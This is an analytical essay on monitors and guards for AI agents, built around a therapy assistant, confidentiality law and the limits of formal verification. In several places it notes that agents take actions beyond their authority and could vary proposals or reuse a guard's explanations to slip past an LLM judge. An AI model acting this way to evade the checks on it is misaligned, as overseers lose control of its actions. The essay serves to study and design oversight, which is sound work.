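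The limit on blocks matters because every new proposal gives the judge another chance to miss a violation. Suppose an agent keeps proposing actions that exceed its authority, and the judge misses each one 17% of the time, the rate Anthropic measured for overeager actions. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of three proposals gets through is 1 − 0.83³, or about 43%. A judge that has stopped one action will probably stop a similar one, so the true figure should be lower, but an agent that varies its proposals could bring it close to 43%.

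Explaining why an action is impermissible can help the agent make a better proposal next. In GRACE, the moral module may send the agent its reasons along with the permitted types of action, because Jahn and colleagues want to avoid "Kafkaesque" situations in which the agent cannot find out why an action is impermissible. But an agent trying to evade the guard could use the same reasons to find a wording that passes.

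Removing data works when the recipient can do without it. The sister, for example, does not need to know about the bread. Giving the location only as "somewhere in the north of the city" might be enough for a curious acquaintance, but it would make an emergency call useless. The guard should also check the edited message, because it is a new proposed action and may still reveal the secret.

Asking a question is useful only if the answer could change the decision. PrivacyFlow can hold a plan until the user answers. A therapy assistant could usefully ask a patient which entrance of the park he is near. But if he has already asked it not to intervene, he would probably also refuse permission to call an ambulance. The assistant could ask a therapist on duty instead, but the therapist would then read what the patient wrote in confidence. The patient should therefore learn at the start who may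 see his messages in an emergency.

### What a guard can enforce by stopping actions

In 2000, Fred Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out what a monitor can achieve if it observes a program step by step and can only halt it. He showed that such a monitor can enforce nothing but safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. The argument has three steps:

1. The monitor observes a single run, so each run must satisfy or break the policy on its own. This excludes noninterference, which compares runs.
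2. The monitor cannot see the future. If the run so far breaks the policy, the monitor has to stop it, even if later steps would have put things right.
3. The monitor must reject a bad run after finitely many steps, or it will never stop it.

A duty to report danger fails at the second step because the assistant has not yet reported anything when a run starts. A monitor that required a report to have been made at every moment would stop the assistant before it could make one.

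A deadline is of limited help. Schneider points out that "nobody waits forever for a resource" becomes a safety property once it includes a maximum waiting time, and a ten-minute deadline does the same for a report. But he adds that monitors of this kind cannot enforce some safety properties. If the assistant has not called when the ten minutes are up, halting it does not produce a call. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, therefore distinguishes actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. A guard can stop a message from being sent, but it cannot stop time from passing or the patient from walking to the park.

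Adding more guards of this kind does not help either. Schneider notes that monitors used together enforce all their policies at once, so each new one can only remove options. Suppose one guard stops any call that names the park and another stops any emergency call that does not give a location. Each rule has a sensible purpose, but together they stop every useful call.

### Guards that insert actions

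A more powerful monitor can also hold actions back or insert its own. Jay Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, studied such monitors in 2005 under the name *edit automata*. They require two things of any monitor. It must be *sound*, meaning that whatever comes out obeys the policy, and *transparent*, meaning that it does not alter the meaning of a run that already obeys. If σ is the run the program attempts, τ the run the monitor lets out and *P* the policy, then

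*P*(τ) must hold, and if *P*(σ) holds, then τ ≅ σ,

where ≅ means "has the same effect as". Without transparency, a monitor could replace every program with a harmless one.

One of their examples is the policy that a program that does anything must eventually perform an audit. A monitor that can only halt would have to stop the program at its first action, because no audit has happened yet. An edit automaton can instead hold back the program's actions while letting it continue as if they had happened, then carry them all out when the program performs the audit.

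This method works for every policy with the *infinite renewal* property, provided that a program can decide whether any finite run complies and that doing nothing complies. Ligatti and colleagues say a policy has this property if an endless run complies exactly when infinitely many of its beginnings comply. All safety properties have it, and so do some liveness properties.

This would let the guard hold back everything else until the assistant had called for help, but it would not ensure that the assistant calls. If the assistant never does, the guard never releases anything, and the patient hears nothing from anyone. That outcome would satisfy the audit policy vacuously, because no action is released, but it may be the worst one available once a patient has announced that he will hurt himself. Their monitor can insert actions, but it reacts only when the program attempts one, so it would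 not make an idle assistant call anyone.

To ensure that an obligation is met, the patient's messages and a clock must therefore be able to trigger the guard, and the guard must have an action it can carry out by itself, such as calling the therapist on duty. Ligatti and colleagues mention that a monitor may lack the secret keys needed to insert an action, and that it cannot pretend to send an e-mail, wait for the reply and then take the e-mail back. These limits would apply here too. The assistant's guard would need access to a telephone and to the patient's location. It would also choose actions itself, as did the guards that steered robots into a person's path, and somebody would have to test how often it calls without good reason.

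### Why doing nothing is not neutral

Software engineers have good reasons to make inaction the default. If a guard wrongly stops a user from deleting a file, the user can delete it tomorrow. But the same default can cause irreversible harm to the patient on his way to the park, who may not be able to wait.

Allowing harm can be wrong even if, as some people hold, causing it is morally worse. A lifeguard who watches a swimmer drown has failed in her duty although she did not push him in, and a therapist has a similar duty of care. The distinction may even count against the guard, because blocking an action can be a way of causing harm. If the assistant proposes to call an ambulance, a guard that blocks the call stops a rescue that was about to begin.

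Unreliability is a good reason to limit what a guard does alone, but it does not justify leaving inaction unchecked. A guard that might wrongly call an ambulance might also wrongly conclude that nobody needs one. It should compare inaction with the other options and pass difficult cases to a person.

### How carefully people approve actions

Passing a case to a person helps only if that person considers it. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so this figure alone does not show carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they read some requests more closely than others. Sixty-two percent of users have used a mode that skips the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions start in that mode.

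In Anthropic's study, paid testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is a plausible explanation, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been those who clicked fastest.

The study also gives an estimate of how much a human check would add to an automatic one. Auto mode let 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands through, and the testers had refused only six of those. Using both checks on every command would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. A reviewer who knew that the automatic check was inconclusive might look harder than these testers did. The testers were also working in a test environment, where a bad command would have had no consequences for them, and Anthropic sells the product that performed better.

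Independent evidence comes from mobile phones, where Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) found in *Android Permissions* that 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions an app requested when they installed it. Only 3% of online survey respondents could answer all three questions about what the permissions meant. Installing an app differs from approving an agent's command, but both involve routine requests that rarely seem to matter.

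A guard should therefore ask rarely and explain why it is asking. This is easier in therapy than in programming, because a clinician who receives two urgent cases a week can read both, but she still needs a rule for when to break confidentiality.

### When therapists may or must break a confidence

In 1969, Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a psychologist at the university's hospital that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him, but they let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, or her family, and Poddar killed her two months later.

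In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the Supreme Court of California held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect potential victims of their patients. The duty applies when a therapist determines, or should have determined by the standards of the profession, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to somebody else. The majority wrote that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins." Reasonable care may mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking some other step.

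Justice William Clark dissented, arguing that patients who could not rely on confidentiality would avoid treatment or hold things back, so the duty could lead to more violence. The majority considered this harm speculative. It also thought it reasonable to accept that therapists would sometimes give unnecessary warnings, because other warnings might save lives.

The *Tarasoff* ruling concerns danger to others. In *Bellah v. Greenspoon* (1978), a California appeal court declined to extend the duty to warn to the case of a patient who was a danger only to herself. The patient in the park is also a danger only to himself, and his case depends more on what the rules permit than on what *Tarasoff* requires.

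HIPAA, the main American health-privacy law, permits but does not require a provider to disclose information when the provider believes in good faith that disclosure is necessary to prevent or lessen a serious and imminent threat to the public or to a person, including the patient. The recipient must be reasonably able to prevent or lessen the threat. An ambulance dispatcher meets that condition, but the patient's employer normally does not. HIPAA applies to health providers, insurers and companies that handle data for them, so it doesn't cover many consumer chatbots.

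The American Psychological Association's ethics code allows psychologists to disclose confidential information without consent, where the law permits, to protect the patient or others from harm. They may report only information relevant to that purpose. Where feasible, they should also discuss the limits of confidentiality at the outset, so that patients know about the exception before they confide anything.

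### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

Chatbot companies have had to decide how far to adopt similar rules. On February 10, 2026, a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI confirmed afterwards that it had closed the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy* (2026).

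An automated system flagged the account, and human reviewers examined it. Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI* summarizes a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen employees debated whether to call the police. They decided that the case did not meet the company's standard of a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others.

Bloomberg Law's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, said Canadians expected companies to escalate credible warning signs "in a timely and responsible way". Michael Geist favoured more transparency instead of police reporting, as the title of his *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026) indicates.

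Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Solomon that the company had since made its criteria more flexible because a user might be dangerous without having discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. She wrote that under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the account to the police if it discovered the account today.

That judgment came after the shooting, so it does not show how many harmless users would also be reported under the new criteria. It is also unclear whether a referral would have prevented the attack. Police said they had already visited the shooter's home several times over mental health concerns.

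OpenAI treats danger to oneself differently. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse* described how, in 2025, the company trained ChatGPT to steer users who wanted to hurt themselves towards help, while human reviewers could report threats against others to the police. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) keeps that division. ChatGPT gives users in distress local crisis resources and, in the most serious cases, directs them to seek emergency help. OpenAI may notify the parents of a teenager in acute distress, and it planned to let adults name a trusted contact. The policy does not mention calling an ambulance for an adult, so the patient in the park would have to call one himself.

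It is hard to judge how well these measures work. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports that Common Sense Media, a non-profit, opened more than a dozen test accounts and found that parents often received alerts about suicide or self-harm late or not at all. OpenAI replied that linking a parent's account can take hours and that much of the testing may have ended before the alerts were active. Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough and that none produced timely alerts.

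OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no baseline for comparison (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). To evaluate the referrals usefully, we would also need to know how many of the people referred were dangerous and how many dangerous users OpenAI did not report. The company plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027 (Engadget, *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*).

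### A threshold for reporting

A simple calculation can show how likely a harm must be before a guard should report it, which the words "credible" and "imminent" do not specify. Let *p* be the probability that serious harm will happen unless somebody intervenes. Let *c* be the damage done by reporting a person who was never in danger, or never dangerous, and *h* the damage done by failing to report a real danger. Assume for now that a report always prevents the harm and that a justified report does no damage.

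The expected cost of reporting is then (1 − *p*)*c*, and the expected cost of not reporting is *ph*. Reporting is better when *ph* > (1 − *p*)*c*, which gives

*p* > *c* / (*c* + *h*).

If *h* is 50 times *c*, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. The guard should then call for help even when it is almost certain the patient is safe. GRACE's reporting rule applies to "foreseeable" harm, and a threshold like this is one way to make that word precise.

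If a report prevents the harm only with probability *q*, the threshold becomes *c* / (*c* + *qh*). With *q* at one half and *h* still 50 times *c*, the threshold is 1/26, or about 3.8%.

A wrongful report can also do more harm than is first apparent. OpenAI told Global News that an unannounced police visit can distress a young person and their family. If Justice Clark was right, reports also discourage other patients from confiding in anyone. If these effects doubled *c*, the threshold would again rise to 3.8%, assuming every report works.

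A low threshold produces many unnecessary reports when danger is rare. In an invented example, 100 of a million patients are in danger, and a screening system flags 90 of them along with 0.1% of everyone else. It flags about 1,090 people, of whom about 8% are in danger. That is well above the 2% threshold, so under the formula all of them should be reported, with about 11 unnecessary reports for each justified one. Whether this is acceptable depends on the ratio of *h* to *c*, and setting that ratio is as much a moral judgment as a measurement.

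A human reviewer can avoid many of these reports. Suppose *c* is 1, *h* is 50, and a review always reaches the right answer but adds a loss of 0.2. Suppose also that if the danger is real, the harm has a 10% chance of happening during the delay. A review then has an expected loss of 0.2 + 5*p*.

| Probability of harm | Cost of not reporting | Cost of reporting at once | Cost of review | Cheapest |
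|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.21 | do not report |
| 2% | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.30 | review |
| 10% | 5.00 | 0.90 | 0.70 | review |
| 20% | 10.00 | 0.80 | 1.20 | report at once |

Review has the lowest expected loss between about 0.4% and 13%, but without the risk from delay, that range would extend up to 80%. A guard that can reach a therapist within a minute should therefore consult her in many more cases than one that has to wait an hour.

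### Confidentiality as a right

Many people would object that confidentiality is a right, and that this calculation treats its loss as just another harm to be weighed against benefits. The patient confided in the assistant on the understanding that it would keep his secret, and a right gives little protection if others may override it whenever the expected benefit outweighs the harm. Of every 51 people reported at the 2% threshold, 50 would lose their privacy over a danger that did not exist, and the benefit to the remaining one does not compensate them. The objection is especially strong in the second park scenario, where the person the report is meant to help has refused it.

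One reply is that the right never extended that far. If a therapist explains at the first session that she will call for help if there is serious danger, she breaks no promise by calling. This is convincing for a patient who heard and understood the explanation, but less so for a chatbot user who accepted pages of terms without reading them. Even the patient would probably not take "serious danger" to include a 2% chance of harm.

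Another reply is that potential victims have rights too. Tatiana Tarasoff had a right to life, which is more than an interest to be weighed against Poddar's privacy. This supports a duty to warn others, but it does not justify overriding the wishes of a patient who threatens only himself. That needs a different justification, such as evidence that the crisis has left him unable to decide.

Anyone who considers the right absolute will reject both replies and must accept silence even when death is certain. Catholic priests accept this for the seal of confession, but neither HIPAA nor the psychologists' code requires it of therapists.

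On a more moderate view, the right is strong but not absolute. The guard could apply the formula but refuse to report below a fixed minimum probability, say 20%, however large the harm. It could also require the assistant to try less intrusive steps first if there is time, and to disclose only what the rescuer needs. In the screening example, a 20% minimum would prevent automatic reports about any of the 1,090 people if the guard could not tell them apart. Human reviewers would handle their cases instead, and the safety of the 90 people in danger would depend on how quickly and well the reviewers worked.

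## What a passed check does and does not guarantee

An operator might want to promise that its therapy assistant never does anything impermissible. To infer this from the fact that a guard passed every action, the operator would need all of the following to be true:

- Every action the assistant takes goes through the guard.
- Any action that satisfies the written constraint is morally permissible.
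- The guard's picture of the situation is true.
- The guard correctly predicts the effects of each action.
- The test is sound: given a true picture and correct predictions, it passes only actions that satisfy the constraint.
- Nothing relevant changes between the check and the execution.
- A course of action made up of permitted actions is itself permitted.

If these premises hold, every action the assistant takes is permissible. No action bypasses the guard, so each one has passed the guard's check. Because the picture of the situation and the predictions are accurate and the test is sound, each action satisfied the constraint when it was checked. Nothing changes between the check and execution, so the action still satisfies the constraint when it runs. Any plan made up of such actions is also permissible.

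Each premise can fail separately, so their failure rates can add up. If each of the six premises about single actions failed for 1% of actions, the guarantee could fail for up to 6% of them. The guarantee also covers only what the assistant does, so it does not ensure that the assistant calls for help when it should.

### Gaps, bad rules and false pictures

Suppose the guard checks messages and phone calls, but the assistant can also edit the patient's calendar, which his sister can see. An entry reading "duck pond, 6 pm" would reach her unchecked. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) call the assumption that no such route exists *effect exclusivity*. It must also hold for the software the agent runs on. The recently disclosed Copy Fail flaw in the Linux kernel, which lets a program gain privileges it should not have, had been there for nearly a decade.

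Even a simple-looking constraint can fail to match morality. Jilk (2016), in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, considers the rule "never kill a human". If the system defines killing by a list of methods, an agent that gains from somebody's death will find a method that is not on the list. If the rule instead forbids causing a death, someone has to define "cause". Translating rules into logic adds further errors. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that automatic translations are usually well-formed but often don't preserve the original meaning, so a proof based on one may give false assurance.

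Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, use a variant of the trolley problem to illustrate a false belief about the situation. A villainess is pulling a lever to send a runaway trolley towards some workers, and you can stop her only by shooting her. But the switch has rusted and she cannot move it, so the shot would injure her without saving anyone. In another variant the switch works, but she is about to change her mind. The mistake there is in predicting what she will do, and better moral reasoning would not correct it or the false belief about the switch.

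In *Towards Safe World Models*, Yu (2026) reviews research on models that predict the effects of actions and concludes that accuracy alone does not establish safety. A model of the patient could be accurate on average, correctly predicting 99 evenings in 100, and still be wrong on the one when he is in danger.

A check is sound if it passes only actions that satisfy the constraint. Language-model judges are not sound, given their measured error rates. Developers can make a check sound by having it refuse every doubtful case, but for some constraints, every sound check also refuses some actions that satisfy the constraint.

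### A document whose readers change

Suppose the assistant keeps notes on the patient in a shared document, and that only his therapist may learn his location.

1. The assistant proposes to add the line "He is at the park."
2. The guard looks up who can read the document, finds only the therapist, and passes the action.
3. A moment later, a clinic administrator shares the document with the patient's sister so that she can see his appointment times.
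4. The assistant writes the line, and the sister reads it.

The guard was right when it checked, but the list of readers changed before the assistant finished writing. Security engineers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* error. The system can prevent it by locking the list until the assistant has finished writing. It can also attach a condition to the write, such as "only if the list of readers is still version 12", so that the write fails if the list has changed. The edits in Althoubi's experiment that quoted the code they were replacing were safe for a similar reason.

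Neither repair helps if the administrator adds the sister the next morning. If the guard counted everybody who might ever gain access as a reader, it would block almost every note. Better options are to send the location to the therapist in a separate message or to recheck the document's contents whenever somebody adds a reader. Rechecking requires a guard that covers the clinic staff's actions as well as the assistant's.

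Delays make such changes more likely. If a therapist approves a message at noon and the assistant sends it at five, the guard should check it again at five.

### Harmful plans made of harmless steps

Over four days, a depressed patient asks the assistant to do the following:

- On Monday, cancel his next appointment with his therapist.
- On Tuesday, mute his sister's messages.
- On Wednesday, turn off the evening check-in.
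- On Thursday, tell his employer that he is taking two weeks' leave.

He is entitled to ask for each of these, and a guard that checks them one at a time would pass them all. Together they leave nobody who would notice if he were in danger, whether or not he intended that.

A guard with memory can catch this if someone gives it an *invariant*, a condition that must hold after every step. Let *I*(*s*) mean that in state *s* at least one person is in regular contact with the patient. Suppose *I* holds at the start, and the guard passes a step from *s* to *s*′ only if *I*(*s*′) holds. Then *I* holds after any number of steps, by induction. The guard would stop Thursday's message to the employer and could refer the case to a clinician.

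This works only if somebody thought of the invariant in advance and the guard can observe every step. If the patient uses two assistants with separate guards, each assistant might carry out two of the requests, and neither guard would detect the pattern.

According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, monitors that check agents as they run offer guarantees for only one step or a few. The survey also describes a study of agents that carry out transactions, in which blocking most individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead to safely completed tasks.

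### Why no checker is right about every program

Agents often write programs and run them. To judge such an action, a guard has to judge everything the program might do, and no procedure can do this correctly for every program.

The proof starts from the *halting problem*, the question of whether a given program ever stops. Suppose a program H always answered this correctly. We could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program stops when given its own text as input. D runs forever if H outputs "yes" and stops if H outputs "no". When D is given its own text, either output from H is wrong, so H cannot exist.

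Rice's theorem (1953) extends this to every property of programs' behaviour that some programs have and others lack. One such property is "never reveals the location". For any program M, we can write a new program that runs M silently and reveals the location if M stops. The new program has this property exactly when M never stops, so a checker that was right about all such programs would solve the halting problem.

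The general proof is almost the same. It uses a silent program, which runs forever and does nothing visible, and a program *q*, chosen so that exactly one of the two has the property. A third program runs M silently and then runs *q*. It behaves like *q* if M stops and like the silent program if M doesn't, so deciding whether it has the property would again decide whether M stops.

Jilk applies Rice's theorem to agents. An agent's policy determines each action based on the history of earlier actions and observations, and each history counts as either good or bad. Jilk assumes that some histories are bad and that an agent that has behaved well so far always has a good action available. Some policies therefore always behave well and others do not, so by the theorem no program can decide, for every policy, whether it always behaves well.

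The proof needs slightly stronger assumptions than Jilk states. His condition lets the good action depend on the agent's next observation, which the agent has not yet received. The proof needs an action that is good whatever the agent observes next and that a program can find.

Englert and colleagues show that the problem remains even for software that always finishes quickly. In their final trolley case, the villainess claims to have reformed and delivers software to control the switch, along with its code. She promises that the software takes at most *c* · *n* + *c* steps on an input of length *n*, for some fixed number *c*. A robot must release her if the software is safe and detain her if any input would make it send a trolley towards workers. The robot has all the relevant information, and exactly one choice is right.

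No robot can always choose correctly. For any program B, one can write control software that, given an input of length *n*, simulates B for *n* steps and misdirects the trolley if B has stopped by then. Every run is short, but some input causes an accident if and only if B eventually stops. A robot that always chose correctly would therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

The theorem is about reading software, and its only moral content is the stipulation about whom the robot should release. One could reply that a robot does nothing wrong by demanding more evidence when it cannot tell whether the software is safe. Englert and colleagues themselves recommend that makers of such machines supply a proof that a computer can check, and they allow that the undecidable cases might be rare.

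Pérez-Acle (2026) shows in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* that no method can prove compliance for every program that complies, although anyone who watches a program that breaks a prohibition for long enough will have proof of the violation. One of his examples is a short program that searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action if it finds one. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved.

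Confidentiality is harder because it depends on comparing runs. In Pérez-Acle's model, which ignores timing, no method can confirm every leak either. Suppose a program messages the patient's sister immediately when he is at home, but when he is at the park it sends the same message only after M stops. If M never stops, the program leaks his location, because his sister gets a message only when he is at home. But someone watching the run at the park can never be sure that the message won't still be sent.

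A time limit makes these questions decidable, since a checker can run the program until the limit. But a checker that is always right cannot be much faster than that in the worst case. If it were, a program could run the checker on itself and still have time to do the opposite of what the checker predicted.

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) derives another limit from the mismatch between what a formal system can describe and how much information individual cases contain. More computing power would not remove this limit.

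### Refusing doubtful cases and restricting the actions

These theorems rule out a checker that gives a correct verdict on every program. A checker can still avoid all false passes if it may refuse some safe programs. Pérez-Acle argues that a guard needs only a checkable set of programs that includes everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse, so the set can leave out other safe programs.

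Every sound checker fails to certify some safe programs. One example is a program that searches for a certificate of its own safety and misbehaves if it finds one. A sound checker can never certify this program, so the program never misbehaves and is therefore safe. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that the hard cases were adversarial rather than typical. This is reassuring about an agent that makes honest mistakes, but much less so about one that is trying to get past the check.

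Another option is to restrict what the agent can do. Jilk describes a "deontological governor", which tests each proposed action against rules that a program can always decide. It does not have to predict everything the agent will ever do, so the theorem about policies does not apply. Its developers can prove it correct once, and the proof still holds if the agent keeps learning. But the problem returns if the agent may create another agent, because the governor would then have to evaluate everything the new agent might do. Jilk suggests requiring the new agent to use the same governor, though it is unclear whether a program can always decide whether an action installs it.

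Moon and Varshney note that the strength of a guarantee depends on how narrow the list of permitted actions is. If the list includes "run any command", the guarantee is worth little. A therapy assistant limited to 20 prepared messages and five contacts would have 100 possible combinations, which a clinician could review in an afternoon. She would still have to consider when each message is appropriate, and the restriction would make the assistant much less useful to its patients.

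### The limits of filters

Guards that read free text may also be unable to recognize some harmful prompts and outputs. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that some language models respond harmfully to prompts that no external filter much faster than the model can distinguish from innocent ones. The proof relies on puzzles that are quick to make but slow to solve, so the model has time to find out what they contain but the filter does not. In some settings, no efficient filter can recognize harmful outputs, even with more computing time than the model.

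These results prove only that such cases exist. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the models in their main proof behave in a contrived way, but note that attacks once considered contrived have later occurred. In 2016, thieves used one to steal more than $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts. The theorem about prompts also applies only to filters that accept most innocent prompts. A stricter filter could still block the harmful prompts, but it would block many innocent ones too.

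Ball and colleagues also criticize the proposal to let a "Scientist AI" check the actions of an untrusted agent. They ask why anyone would use the untrusted agent if the checker has to be just as capable. This objection is weaker when checking work is easier than doing it. For example, finding a proof that a program is safe may take months, but a simple proof checker can verify it in seconds.

### What a clean test record shows

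Where nobody can prove that a guard is sound, its developers can test it. Let *p* be the probability that the guard fails in one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

We can then be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/*n*.

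| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 160 | 1.9% |
| 720 | 0.4% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 300,000 | 0.001%, or one in 100,000 |

The best guards in the test of authorization evidence judged all 160 cases correctly, and all 720 attempts to hijack Claude Code in auto mode failed. Even if the trials had been independent, these results would not rule out failure rates of up to about 1.9% and 0.4%, respectively, at 95% confidence.

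Showing that a guard fails at most once in 100,000 trials takes 300,000 trials without a failure. If a clinician needed a minute to judge each trial, judging them all would take 5,000 hours, or more than two years full-time. A service that handled a million actions a day using a guard with that failure rate could still have ten failures a day.

A single failure in *n* independent trials raises the 95% upper bound on the failure rate from about 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*. Althoubi built an editing tool that refuses ambiguous matches, and it silently made one wrong edit in 8,320 trials, a rate of 0.012%. If the trials were independent, the upper bound would be 0.057%. But his benchmark contains only 640 edits, and many trials repeat the same edit under different conditions, so the real uncertainty is greater.

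The bound applies only if somebody recognizes every failure and the trials resemble real use. An attacker's inputs probably will not resemble the trials. If the developers replace the model behind the guard, they have to start counting trials again.

### The dispute over guaranteed safety

A proof can cover inputs that nobody thought to test. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes building AI systems around three components. A *world model* describes how the system affects its surroundings, and a *safety specification* states what must hold. A *verifier* then shows that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model, for example with a formal proof or a bound on the probability of failure. Jahn and colleagues present GRACE as extending this programme to ethics.

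Proofs are most attractive when a capable adversary might search for flaws that the tests missed. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that proofs can eliminate whole classes of vulnerabilities, rather than patching them one at a time. In the past, few engineers could write such proofs, and the work was extremely slow, but AI programming agents may greatly reduce the effort required.

In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that even with a proof, somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather identify the threats and work on them directly. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that engineers have understood the practical limits of such proofs for decades. Dickson is extremely sceptical that they will provide strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. *In response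 to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, which defends the approach, calls these the two most substantive critiques its author knows of.

The strength of the objection about world models depends on the specification. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* notes that a world model need not be complete, and that the detail it needs depends on what the system must satisfy. The objection has little force against a proof that the assistant dials only numbers on a list, which requires an accurate model of its software and phone connection. It seems close to decisive against a proof that a call will leave the patient safer, because that requires an accurate model of the patient, the dispatcher and the ambulance service.

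Research on better world models is at an early stage. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists models with formal guarantees as a priority but acknowledges that they are still hard to build. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn to predict their surroundings and also build a symbolic model that a verifier can analyse. According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, no current approach combines soundness, completeness, scalability, a reliable connection to meaning, and usefulness.

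Moon and Varshney verified PocketFlow, a small framework that turns a language model's outputs into actions. They proved that, whatever sequence of actions the language model outputs from the framework's fixed list, the framework reads files only inside a given folder, uses only approved tools and stops after a set number of steps. The proof requires no assumptions about the language model and no model of the outside world. Moon and Varshney used language models to write the specifications and proofs, and a proof checker verified each part in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds.

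The guarantee covers the framework's actions but not the meaning of what the agent writes. A similar proof for the therapy assistant could ensure that it writes only to people on an approved list. But if the patient's sister were on that list, the assistant could still tell her about the bread for the ducks.

Automatic checks can also miss an empty specification. Moon and Varshney tested their method on a second agent, whose operations did not fit the template for the safety rules. When the language model writing the rules could also read the agent's code, it left the relevant field blank. Every possible run then satisfied the rule about that field vacuously, yet the specification passed all three automatic quality checks and the proof checker accepted the proof.
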